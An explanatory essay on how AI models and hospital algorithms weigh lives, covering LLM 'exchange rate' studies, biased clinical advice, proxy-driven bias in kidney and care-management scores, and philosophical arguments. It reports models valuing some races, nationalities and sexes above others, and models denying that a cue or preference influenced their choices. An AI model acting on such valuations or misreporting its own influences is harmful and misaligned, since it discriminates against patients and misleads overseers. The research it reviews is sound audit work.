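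They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that outcome. Each utility also has a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers:

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((utility of X − utility of Y) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. It turns a gap of zero into a 50% chance and a large positive gap into nearly 100%.

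Next, they took the utilities of saving different numbers of people from one group and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives saved, b is the utility of saving one member of the group, and a sets how fast utility rises with N. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each additional life therefore adds less utility than the one before, even within a single group.

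The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of lives in two groups that have the same utility. If a is the same for both:

a × ln(N₁) + b₁ = a × ln(N₂) + b₂

N₁ ÷ N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a)

If b is 0.3 higher for the second group and a is 0.1, the rate is exp(3), so about 20 lives in the first group count as much as one in the second.

A weak bias can produce a rate this extreme. Suppose both spreads are 1. With a gap of 0.3, the model saves one person from the favoured group, rather than one from the other, 58% of the time. It would also save twenty people rather than one person *from the same group* only 58% of the time. The rate is high because the number of lives hardly affects the model's answers. If a were 1, the same gap would give a rate of only 1.35. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing a. If a differs between the groups, the rate also changes with the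 number of lives at stake, so no single figure describes it.

### What the early measurements found

For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. The nationalities, from most to least valued, were Nigerian, Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

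The researchers argue that these are real values and not random answers. The largest models' preferences were circular (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in under 1% of the sampled sets of three options. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long programming task.

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, used a similar method on newer models. Several of them valued white lives far below others:

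| Model | White lives equal to one Black life | White lives equal to one South Asian life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 | about 20 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the non-white groups almost equally. Most models valued women above men, by a ratio of about 1.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 for GPT-5 Mini. Gaps between religions were smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash put Jews first and Christians last. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave atheists a low value, but GPT-4o did not. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, came close to equality on both race and sex. Arctotherium thought xAI had done this deliberately, but offered no direct evidence.

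The largest gaps concerned immigration, and they cast doubt on what the method measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other immigration category, and roughly 7,000 times as much as US immigration officers. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from last, ahead of only the officers, although the two phrases describe largely the same people. If the ranking depended only on who the people were, the phrases would hardly land near opposite ends of the list, so at least part of the gap between them must reflect the tone in which writers use each one.

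### What the question seems to ask

A critic who reran the published code thought GPT-4o might be treating the options as news reports. News that doctors have cured an American of malaria is partly bad, because malaria is so rare in the United States that the case may point to an outbreak. A reader could therefore prefer to hear about a cured Nigerian without valuing Nigerians more. To rule this out, the critic took a question that offered 600 saved Christians or 500 saved Muslims and added that the members of the group not chosen would die.

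| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Other group's deaths stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared.

Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, replied that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so learning of such a patient in one country reveals little else about the world. Mazeika also said that stating the deaths describes different outcomes, which may properly have different utilities, but that a choice between saving two groups already implies that the other group dies. The last two points are hard to reconcile, because if the original question already implied the deaths, stating them should have changed little. Mazeika accepted that the models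 don't contain one single utility function.

### Neutral answers and time to think

The forced choice creates a problem also seen in the Moral Machine. People who had to pick a victim there showed preferences that most of them dropped when they could choose equal treatment. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could give indifference as an answer.

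Mazeika and colleagues had tried to account for indifference by averaging each model's answers over both orders of the outcomes. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging turns such answers into a 50% chance for each outcome, and the fitted utilities then predict a model's other choices better. But the method still records a slight preference as a preference. A model that picks the Japanese patient every time when that patient is option "A", and one time in ten when that patient is option "B", averages 55%. If the model's choices also change little with the number of lives at stake, that 55% can produce a large exchange rate.

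Offering models a neutral option isn't a perfect test either. Developers train models to avoid discriminatory statements, so a model might answer "equal" but still favour one group whenever it has to choose, such as when a hospital has only one bed.

Mazeika also said that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and likened the results without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements. The results with reasoning seem more relevant to a hospital, which would presumably let a model reason before it recommended who gets a bed, than to a cheap program that sorts thousands of messages and answers each immediately.

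Reasoning can make models easier to sway with examples. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose between groups of one to ten people who differed in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness. They then added a short cue, such as a sentence in which the user expressed a preference for one group. On average, a cue shifted the share of choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating the test without one shifted it by about 1 point. When the models reasoned first, the user's preference affected their choices much less, but the effect of three earlier examples that each saved the smaller group more than tripled. The models seemed to treat the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow.

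That matters because a hospital might well give a model a few past decisions as a guide. If those decisions favoured richer patients, a model that reasons might copy the bias more faithfully than one that doesn't.

Some cues had the opposite of the intended effect. In one case, DeepSeek had to choose between five young people and six old ones. It normally saved the old, but when a cue urged it to save them, it saved the young in six of eight trials. GPT-5.2 without reasoning shifted away from the group the cue favoured in 75% of the cases where a cue had a clear effect. Its later answers usually identified the cue correctly and denied that it had made any difference. Asking a model whether something influenced it is therefore a poor check. Finding no bias in a plain question is also a poor check, because 44% of the comparisons that looked neutral at first were easier to push towards one group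 than the other.

### The same choice inside another task

People rarely give a model a bare choice between A and B; the choice comes up while the model is writing something for them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, tested whether the task changes what models choose. It gave five models the same choices as a plain question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for several hundred words before answering. About half of the 1.2 million choices concerned matters such as which country has "better vibes". The rest compared 50 outcomes, including one death prevented in each of seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, and changes to the AI itself.

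The broad order hardly changed, since nuclear war ranked low in every task. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and the order within the "human life" category was among the least stable. This helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found such stable utilities. When a list contains both kayaks and asteroid strikes, its overall order can stay almost the same while the small gaps between nationalities change a lot.

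For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed between tasks by a factor of 2.47. The factor was 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable model was less consistent. The amount of money that equalled a human life, roughly comparable to the value of a statistical life (VSL), varied by a factor of 1.89.

Trhlik and colleagues calculate these rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero, so the rates don't show how many lives in one region equal one in another. If saving a life has a utility of 2.0 in one region and 1.9 in another, their rate is 1.05, but under the logarithmic formula with a = 0.1, 2.7 lives in the second region would equal one in the first. The factor of 2.47 therefore can't be applied to the ten American lives that equalled one Japanese life. The rates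 also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more. Changes in rank don't have this problem. In the school-essay task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog task and for none in the other three tasks.

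### What would count as a stable preference

If a model really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it would save one Japanese patient rather than five Americans. It would make the same choice whichever option came first, when the prompt stated the deaths, when it reasoned before answering, and in a hospital memo as well as a school essay. It would also make that choice when it could flip a coin instead. It would give the same people the same value under another name, and it would reliably save ten Americans rather than one. GPT-4o failed the rewording test by a wide margin, and evidence from other models makes it doubtful that many would pass the other tests.

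The language of the question might matter too. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found that most of the eleven models they tested accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Their scenarios didn't ask whose life to save, but their findings suggest that Mazeika and colleagues' stable results across languages may not hold for every moral question.

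A preference should also affect what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The critic objected that no painting was in danger and that a model can easily recognise a hypothetical question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests instead whether models produce better work for outcomes they prefer, which included saving people of particular religions or countries. It made 8,400 blind comparisons between work linked to an outcome the model had ranked highly and work linked to one it had ranked low. More than half were ties, and overall the models did no better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. This result counts against the idea that fitted utilities act as general goals, though a model might still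 favour a group when it chooses whom to save, since that is a different task from writing a good report.

The biases originally measured can still kill someone if a hospital happens to use wording that brings them out. Their instability also makes them harder to correct, because an auditor can't measure them once and adjust for them.

### Models and the kidney survey

Tests that describe patients in more detail give a better idea of how a model would handle a medical choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a paper from the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, put the questions from earlier surveys of people to nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

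In 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. When they differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models agreed with the majority less often about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

The models also combined traits differently from people. The researchers used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, in which people generally put age before drinking but would sometimes choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Many models put drinking first, and Llama 3.3 always chose the light drinker over the heavy one. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other traits. Such absolute priorities have no exchange rate, because no improvement in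 an older patient's health, for example, could make up for their age.

In a third set of questions, the models chose the same patient as people did when that patient had the advantage on every trait. When traits conflicted and people disagreed with one another, most of the models often chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain. They also came close to judging social worth, because they gave more weight than people did to the hours a patient would work after the transplant and often let no other trait outweigh a record of serious crimes.

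The models answered more consistently than people did. In the 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often, but most of the models almost never did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. When people are almost evenly split, a model that always gives the same answer hides their disagreement from the doctor who reads it, although a hospital may want the same question to get the same answer every time.

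Further training made the models better at predicting people's choices. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77% of the test choices correctly, up from 58% before the training. A decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, reached 78%. For this task, a hospital could get about the same accuracy from a rule that its staff can read.

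The training was less successful at teaching the models which choices people find hard. The models began to choose the coin and learned roughly how often people do, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar with a wider range of outcomes. They trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73% to 91% on questions left out of the training. Another language model played six people per question, using profiles drawn from American census data, so the small model was trained on one model's simulation of American opinion rather than real citizens' votes.

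### Clinical advice that changes with a label

A doctor using a language model is more likely to describe one patient and ask what to do than to ask it to choose between two. Researchers can test for bias here by changing only the patient's stated social group, since any consistent difference in the advice must then come from that change.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, one with no social label and 31 that placed the patient in a particular group. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health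 assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors judged necessary. Zack and colleagues (2024) had also found that GPT-4's treatment plans varied with a patient's race and sex.

Some differences can be justified. A homeless patient may have nowhere to keep a medicine that needs refrigeration, so a good doctor might suggest another one. Giving richer patients more scans for the same symptoms is much harder to justify medically. The bias also doesn't run in the same direction as the exchange rates. A model that would save Black patients first in a forced choice could still give them worse advice, by missing a test they need or recommending a risky procedure they don't. Correcting one bias therefore might not correct the other.

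### What developers tell their models

The preferences found in these tests conflict with the companies' published instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, forbids discrimination based on protected traits unless the law requires it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values a model should weigh. Neither document sets an exchange rate between groups, so the rates in GPT-4o and Claude look like side effects of training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the text the models learned from, because larger models from different companies had similar utilities.

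An instruction to treat people equally rules out giving someone's life less weight because they are American or Christian, but it doesn't determine who gets the last hospital bed, and neither does the same principle in a hospital policy. Unless the developer or the hospital decides who should get it, the model's answer will depend on its training and on how someone happens to word the request.

There appear to be no published exchange rates for models released in the second half of 2026. A hospital that wanted to use one of these models would have to run these tests itself, with its own wording and examples and the task it plans to give the model.

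## Exclusion through measurements and proxies

The input to the language models in those tests identified some patients as Black or Christian. Simpler software can put a group at a disadvantage without any data on who belongs to it, or because it uses an adjustment for group membership that doctors added to make a measurement more accurate. The problem may be in the target variable, in a measurement that the software treats as accurate, or in records shaped by how hospitals treated people in the past.

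### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so software picks out candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

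The program computed a score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions, costs, age and sex. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

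The cause was the target variable, which was the cost of each patient's care the following year. The program predicted this well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost forecasts would have found nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' mistrust of doctors and doctors' bias.

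The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each model was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of selected patients who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
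| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is partly meant to save money. Predicting avoidable cost is a reasonable compromise, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies.

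The study's best-known figure is a larger increase in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers used the original scores but replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which cannot be known when a forecast is made, so the retrained models give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

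Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band, at the rate doctors enrolled them, would have made that share 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined illness with cost cut this excess to 7,758, or by 84%, without any change to the type of model or its inputs. (The five-year cap in the UK's liver score is also a fault in the target.)

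### A race term inside a kidney test

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood. A formula converts that level into an estimated filtration rate, which is normally above 90 in adults under 60. American adults start to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney when their rate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney.

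Poff (2022), in *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*, traces the race term to a 1999 study of 197 Black and 1,304 white patients. The Black patients had more creatinine in their blood at the same measured level of kidney function, so the researchers added a multiplier for Black patients. A 2009 formula that became one of the most widely used kept the idea:

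estimate for a Black patient = 1.16 × estimate for anyone else of the same age and sex with the same creatinine

Supporters attributed the difference to muscle mass. But the participants weren't representative of Black Americans, and the researchers had incomplete data on diet, medicines and other illnesses, which also affect creatinine.

*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose estimate is 19 without the race term and 22 with it. With that blood result, a white patient would start to earn waiting time at once, but a Black patient would have to wait until the estimate without the race term fell to 17.2 (the threshold of 20 divided by the race multiplier of 1.16). If that estimate fell by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.2 would take about 1.4 years.

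Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, calculated the delay caused by the race term for 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease. The median time for their estimated kidney function to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the term and 12.0 years without it. In the SOFA scores used in triage, creatinine instead makes Black patients look sicker than they are.

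In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula, fitted without race. OPTN, the national organ-sharing network, barred formulas with race terms from 27 July 2022, but this did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In December 2022 its board voted unanimously to make hospitals find those patients and backdate their waiting time, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The committees behind the plan had intended it to be voluntary because they expected hospitals to object to the work, but most commenters wanted it to be compulsory. Good Morning America reported on a patient named Evans, whose waiting-time start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

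Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 people had waiting time restored, with a median gain of 1.7 years (HealthDay, 2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a gain of that size could move someone a long way up the list. The study reported by HealthDay linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. It found no significant change in transplant rates among other candidates, even though moving one patient up the list moves others down. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes at the time may have contributed to these results.

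### Lower norms for Black football players

The National Football League's settlement over brain injuries used a similar adjustment. Retired players could claim money for dementia if tests showed that their thinking had declined enough. Most had no test results from before their careers, so assessors estimated a player's original ability from the average score of similar people. They often used separate averages for Black and white people, and the Black average was lower.

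Suppose the average score is 50 for white players and 45 for Black players, and a player qualifies for payment by scoring at least 15 points below the average for their race. If a white player and a Black player each score 33, only the white player gets paid, because that score is 17 points below the white average but 12 points below the Black average.

Psychologists had developed such norms partly to avoid diagnosing brain damage in healthy people who scored low because of poor schooling or other disadvantages. The adjustment can protect a Black patient in a clinic from a false diagnosis, but in the settlement it made a real decline harder to prove. Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league and the players' lawyers agreed the next year to stop using race norms, and a judge approved the change in 2022. Players whose claims had been hurt by the norms could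 have their tests rescored.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate was a neural network, whose workings nobody could interpret. Another model, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

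Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The records were accurate, but they described what happened to people with asthma who got the best care available.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under intensive care, 10% of other patients die under ordinary care, and 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home. A model trained only on the recorded deaths would estimate the risk at 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital then sent the "low-risk" asthma patients home, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%, because the 5% estimate holds only for asthma patients who receive intensive care.

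The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same rule and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. One of them, Rich Caruana, later helped build a model that was about as accurate as the network and that doctors could read and edit.

Records can also contain the prejudice of the people who made the decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that in the 1980s built a program to sort applications based on its staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff apparently had. In the asthma case, the deaths were recorded correctly, but the model lacked information about what would have happened without intensive care, so more accurate records would not fix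 the problem.

### Why deleting a column may not help

Even if a hospital deleted asthma from the pneumonia data, a model might still identify patients with asthma by their inhaler prescriptions. The same can happen with race. Suppose a hospital has 50 places in a programme for seriously ill patients, and 100 equally ill patients, half from group A and half from group B. The software predicts cost using data that include where patients live but not their group. Past spending was low in the north, which has few clinics.

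| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seriously ill patients | 50 | 50 |
| Living in the north, where past spending was low | 40 | 10 |
| Living in the south, where past spending was high | 10 | 40 |
| Selected for the 50 places | 10 | 40 |

The software gives every place to southerners because it predicts higher costs for them. It therefore selects 20% of group A and 80% of group B, although the two groups are equally ill. Deleting the address as well might not help if the data also show which clinic each patient uses, because the clinic can act as a proxy for the address.

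If the hospital had removed the group column from all its records, nobody could fill in this table. An auditor would see that the software had selected 50 ill people from the south, but not that only 10 of them belonged to group A.

Adding each patient's group to the software's data wouldn't solve the problem either, because the software would still predict cost. If it predicted illness instead, all 100 patients would tie, and a lottery would give each group about 25 places.

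Sometimes the software itself needs the column that records each patient's group, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. Suppose a hospital wants to predict illness, and past spending is the best clue it has. Spending of $6,000 might indicate serious illness in group A, whose members struggle to get care, but mild illness in group B. Unless the model's data include each patient's group, it can't learn this difference and will underestimate illness in group A. The American liver score similarly gives women extra points to correct a measurement.

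### Should software use group data?

The kidney formula and the football settlement are strong evidence for leaving race out of calculations. Both applied a group average to individuals, who may differ greatly from it. The kidney calculators offered only "Black" and "not Black", with no option for people of mixed ancestry. Storing data on race is also risky, as the Dutch population register showed.

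*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the race term, arguing that patients whose kidneys work equally well should get the same treatment, even if their creatinine levels differ. If Black patients do have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, a formula that ignores this will make them look sicker than they are. This can also harm them, because doctors may withhold a drug or lower its dose when they think the kidneys are failing.

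Data from Zelnick and colleagues help to test this argument. For 311 of the Black patients, they could compare the estimates with direct measurements, which involve injecting a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. The table gives the average error, with a plus sign where the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Measured kidney function | With race term | Without race term |
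| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

The race term made the estimate worse near the threshold of 20, where it delayed the start of people's waiting time. Between 40 and 45, it made the estimate almost exact. The defenders' argument therefore has some merit for milder disease, but not for the transplant list. These figures describe the old formula with its race term removed, not the new formula that the task force recommended.

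Leaving out race doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A formula based on the blood protein cystatin C has no race term, but it overestimated these patients' kidney function by 5.6 points on average. OPTN's rules also accept a direct measurement, which takes hours but could be worthwhile for a patient close to the threshold, and would make the dispute about race irrelevant.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, object to simply removing sensitive data, because most of the remaining data carry traces of the same bias. They propose mapping how group membership affects each recorded fact, then asking whether the software would have made the same decision if the person had belonged to another group. This test depends on having the correct map, which can't be identified from the data alone. They add that if ethnicity affects nearly every fact in the map, an algorithm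 may be the wrong tool.

A hospital can keep race out of a formula and still record it to check results and repair harm. The American transplant system barred race from the kidney estimate, and six months later it required hospitals to use recorded race to find the patients whom the old estimate had delayed. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, calls race the first criterion for getting waiting time back. Without that record, hospitals could not have known whose old estimates included the race multiplier. The case for deleting race from patients' records is therefore much weaker than the case for removing it from the formula.

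### Recent checks

The correction of kidney transplant waiting times is still incomplete. Hospitals needed an old laboratory report to prove that a patient had lost time, according to a sample patient letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023). *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 had been credited with extra waiting time, while 104 had not because the hospital lacked the records it needed. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list for other reasons, and nine had died.

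Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained waiting time in the first year, according to CU Anschutz, but that figure doesn't show how many should have. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* cites the 2026 study's researchers as saying that hospitals have applied the policy unevenly. In June 2025 an OPTN committee asked the board to require hospitals to document how they confirm each candidate's race and search for old results, and to tell every candidate what they found.

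There appears to be no public audit from 2025 or 2026 of how many American health systems still use predicted cost to choose patients for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one manufacturer could fix most of the problem, but products across the industry usually predicted cost. Hospitals also can't tell what a "risk score" predicts from its name.

Bias can also enter after the software has ranked patients. *Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues, 2025) studied how American transplant centres responded to organ offers for particular patients. Centres were significantly less likely to accept livers and lungs for Black patients. Prejudice may not explain the whole gap, because the allocation scores left out some medical factors that made Black patients harder to match. But patients whose centres turned down an offer tended to die sooner, and a fairer score would not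 help a patient whose centre kept refusing organs.

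## Arguments for and against writing the judgement down

Many critics of these systems want better rules, but others think nobody should write such rules. They argue that moral judgement can't be expressed as rules, that human lives must not be weighed against each other, or that the number of people saved isn't what matters. All three arguments are older than these systems, and they apply as much to a hospital's printed policy as to its software.

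### Cases that no rule foresees

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws have to be general, while human affairs vary too much for a general rule to be right every time. When a law gives the wrong answer in an unusual case, "the error is not in the law nor in the legislator" but in the subject matter. Aristotle's remedy is equity, which means deciding the case as the legislator would have if he had known about it. He compares equity to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

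The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could reduce an adult's moral outlook to a code. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post, quotes his claim that however subtle the code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". A small example of such a case is the home-care form that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

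The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that a treatment would prolong a patient's life is usually a reason to give it, but perhaps not if the patient is dying in pain and has asked doctors to stop. In a simple points system, by contrast, a fact that adds two points for one patient adds two for every patient.

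Dancy's objection is a good one against simple scores, but not against all rules. His critics reply that a rule can include the conditions under which a fact matters, such as "unless the patient has refused treatment". Dancy could answer that the list of conditions never ends. That may be true of morality as a whole, but a hospital needs a rule for only one kind of decision. It can add a condition when a new case exposes a gap, though someone may die before the hospital notices it.

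The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply the argument to autonomous weapons. They say machines can't exercise moral judgement because that would require people to write the judgement down as rules, which people can't do. *Should we stop killer robots?* replies that a program might learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Language models give moral answers this way, but their answers often change with the wording of the question, so learning from examples doesn't guarantee good judgement.

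People exercised the moral judgement behind a liver score when they chose the formula, so the software only has to apply it. The argument has more force against a weapon that must work out during a battle whether an attack is proportionate, since nobody can settle that beforehand.

Even there, a machine might make fewer mistakes. In the blog post's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with none does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues object that the machine still wouldn't act for the right reasons, though they accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh this. The advantage in this example probably should, because 15 fewer wrong attacks in every hundred matter more to the people under fire than the attacker's reasons do.

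Such figures make sense only where people agree on what counts as a mistake. Investigators can sometimes establish whether a target was a fighter, but no record shows who *should* have received a hospital bed. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system's choices are ethical, because the benchmark's designers would have to assume that moral questions have objectively correct answers. They suggest asking instead which values a system follows and whose they are. The same difficulty limits the research, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which rules often outperform experts, because much of it compares predictions with known outcomes.

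### Dignity and the hijacked aircraft

Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. If he is right, a rule that treats two lives as worth more than one seems to mistakenly treat people as goods.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar idea in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. The court held that this treated innocent passengers as "mere objects" in an operation to save others. It rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person with minutes to live has the same dignity as anyone else. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction".

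The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but the court said it may use only constitutional means. Shooting down an aircraft with only attackers aboard would not violate their dignity, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, the provision was also void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

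The judges also doubted that anyone on the ground could know enough in time. Suppose an aircraft carries 100 innocent people and would kill 1,000 more if it hit its target. Shooting it down reduces expected deaths whenever the chance of an attack is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. If there were ten such aircraft, each with a 10% chance of being used in an attack, minimising expected deaths would mean shooting down all ten. That would kill 1,000 passengers to prevent, on average, one crash that would have killed 1,100 people. Nine hundred of those passengers would otherwise have landed safely.

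The better objection to shooting down the aircraft is that the state would deliberately kill people it has a duty to protect. The claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is less convincing. A surgeon who kills a patient for organs needs that patient's body, but shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if it had no passengers.

That objection hardly applies to a hospital with one free bed, where the illness kills whoever doesn't get the bed. The same court later accepted a patient's chance of survival as a criterion for triage. Dignity rules out ranking people by their worth, but a hospital can still choose between patients. The objection is more serious for software that directs a vehicle or a bomb towards someone.

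The judges decided only that parliament may not declare such killings lawful in advance. They left open how criminal law should treat an official who gave the order anyway. Someone could therefore believe that a minister should be forgiven for shooting down the aircraft and still oppose a written rule for when to do it.

### Do the numbers count?

In a 1977 paper, the philosopher John Taurek imagined six people who need the same drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, even if there were fifty others instead of five.

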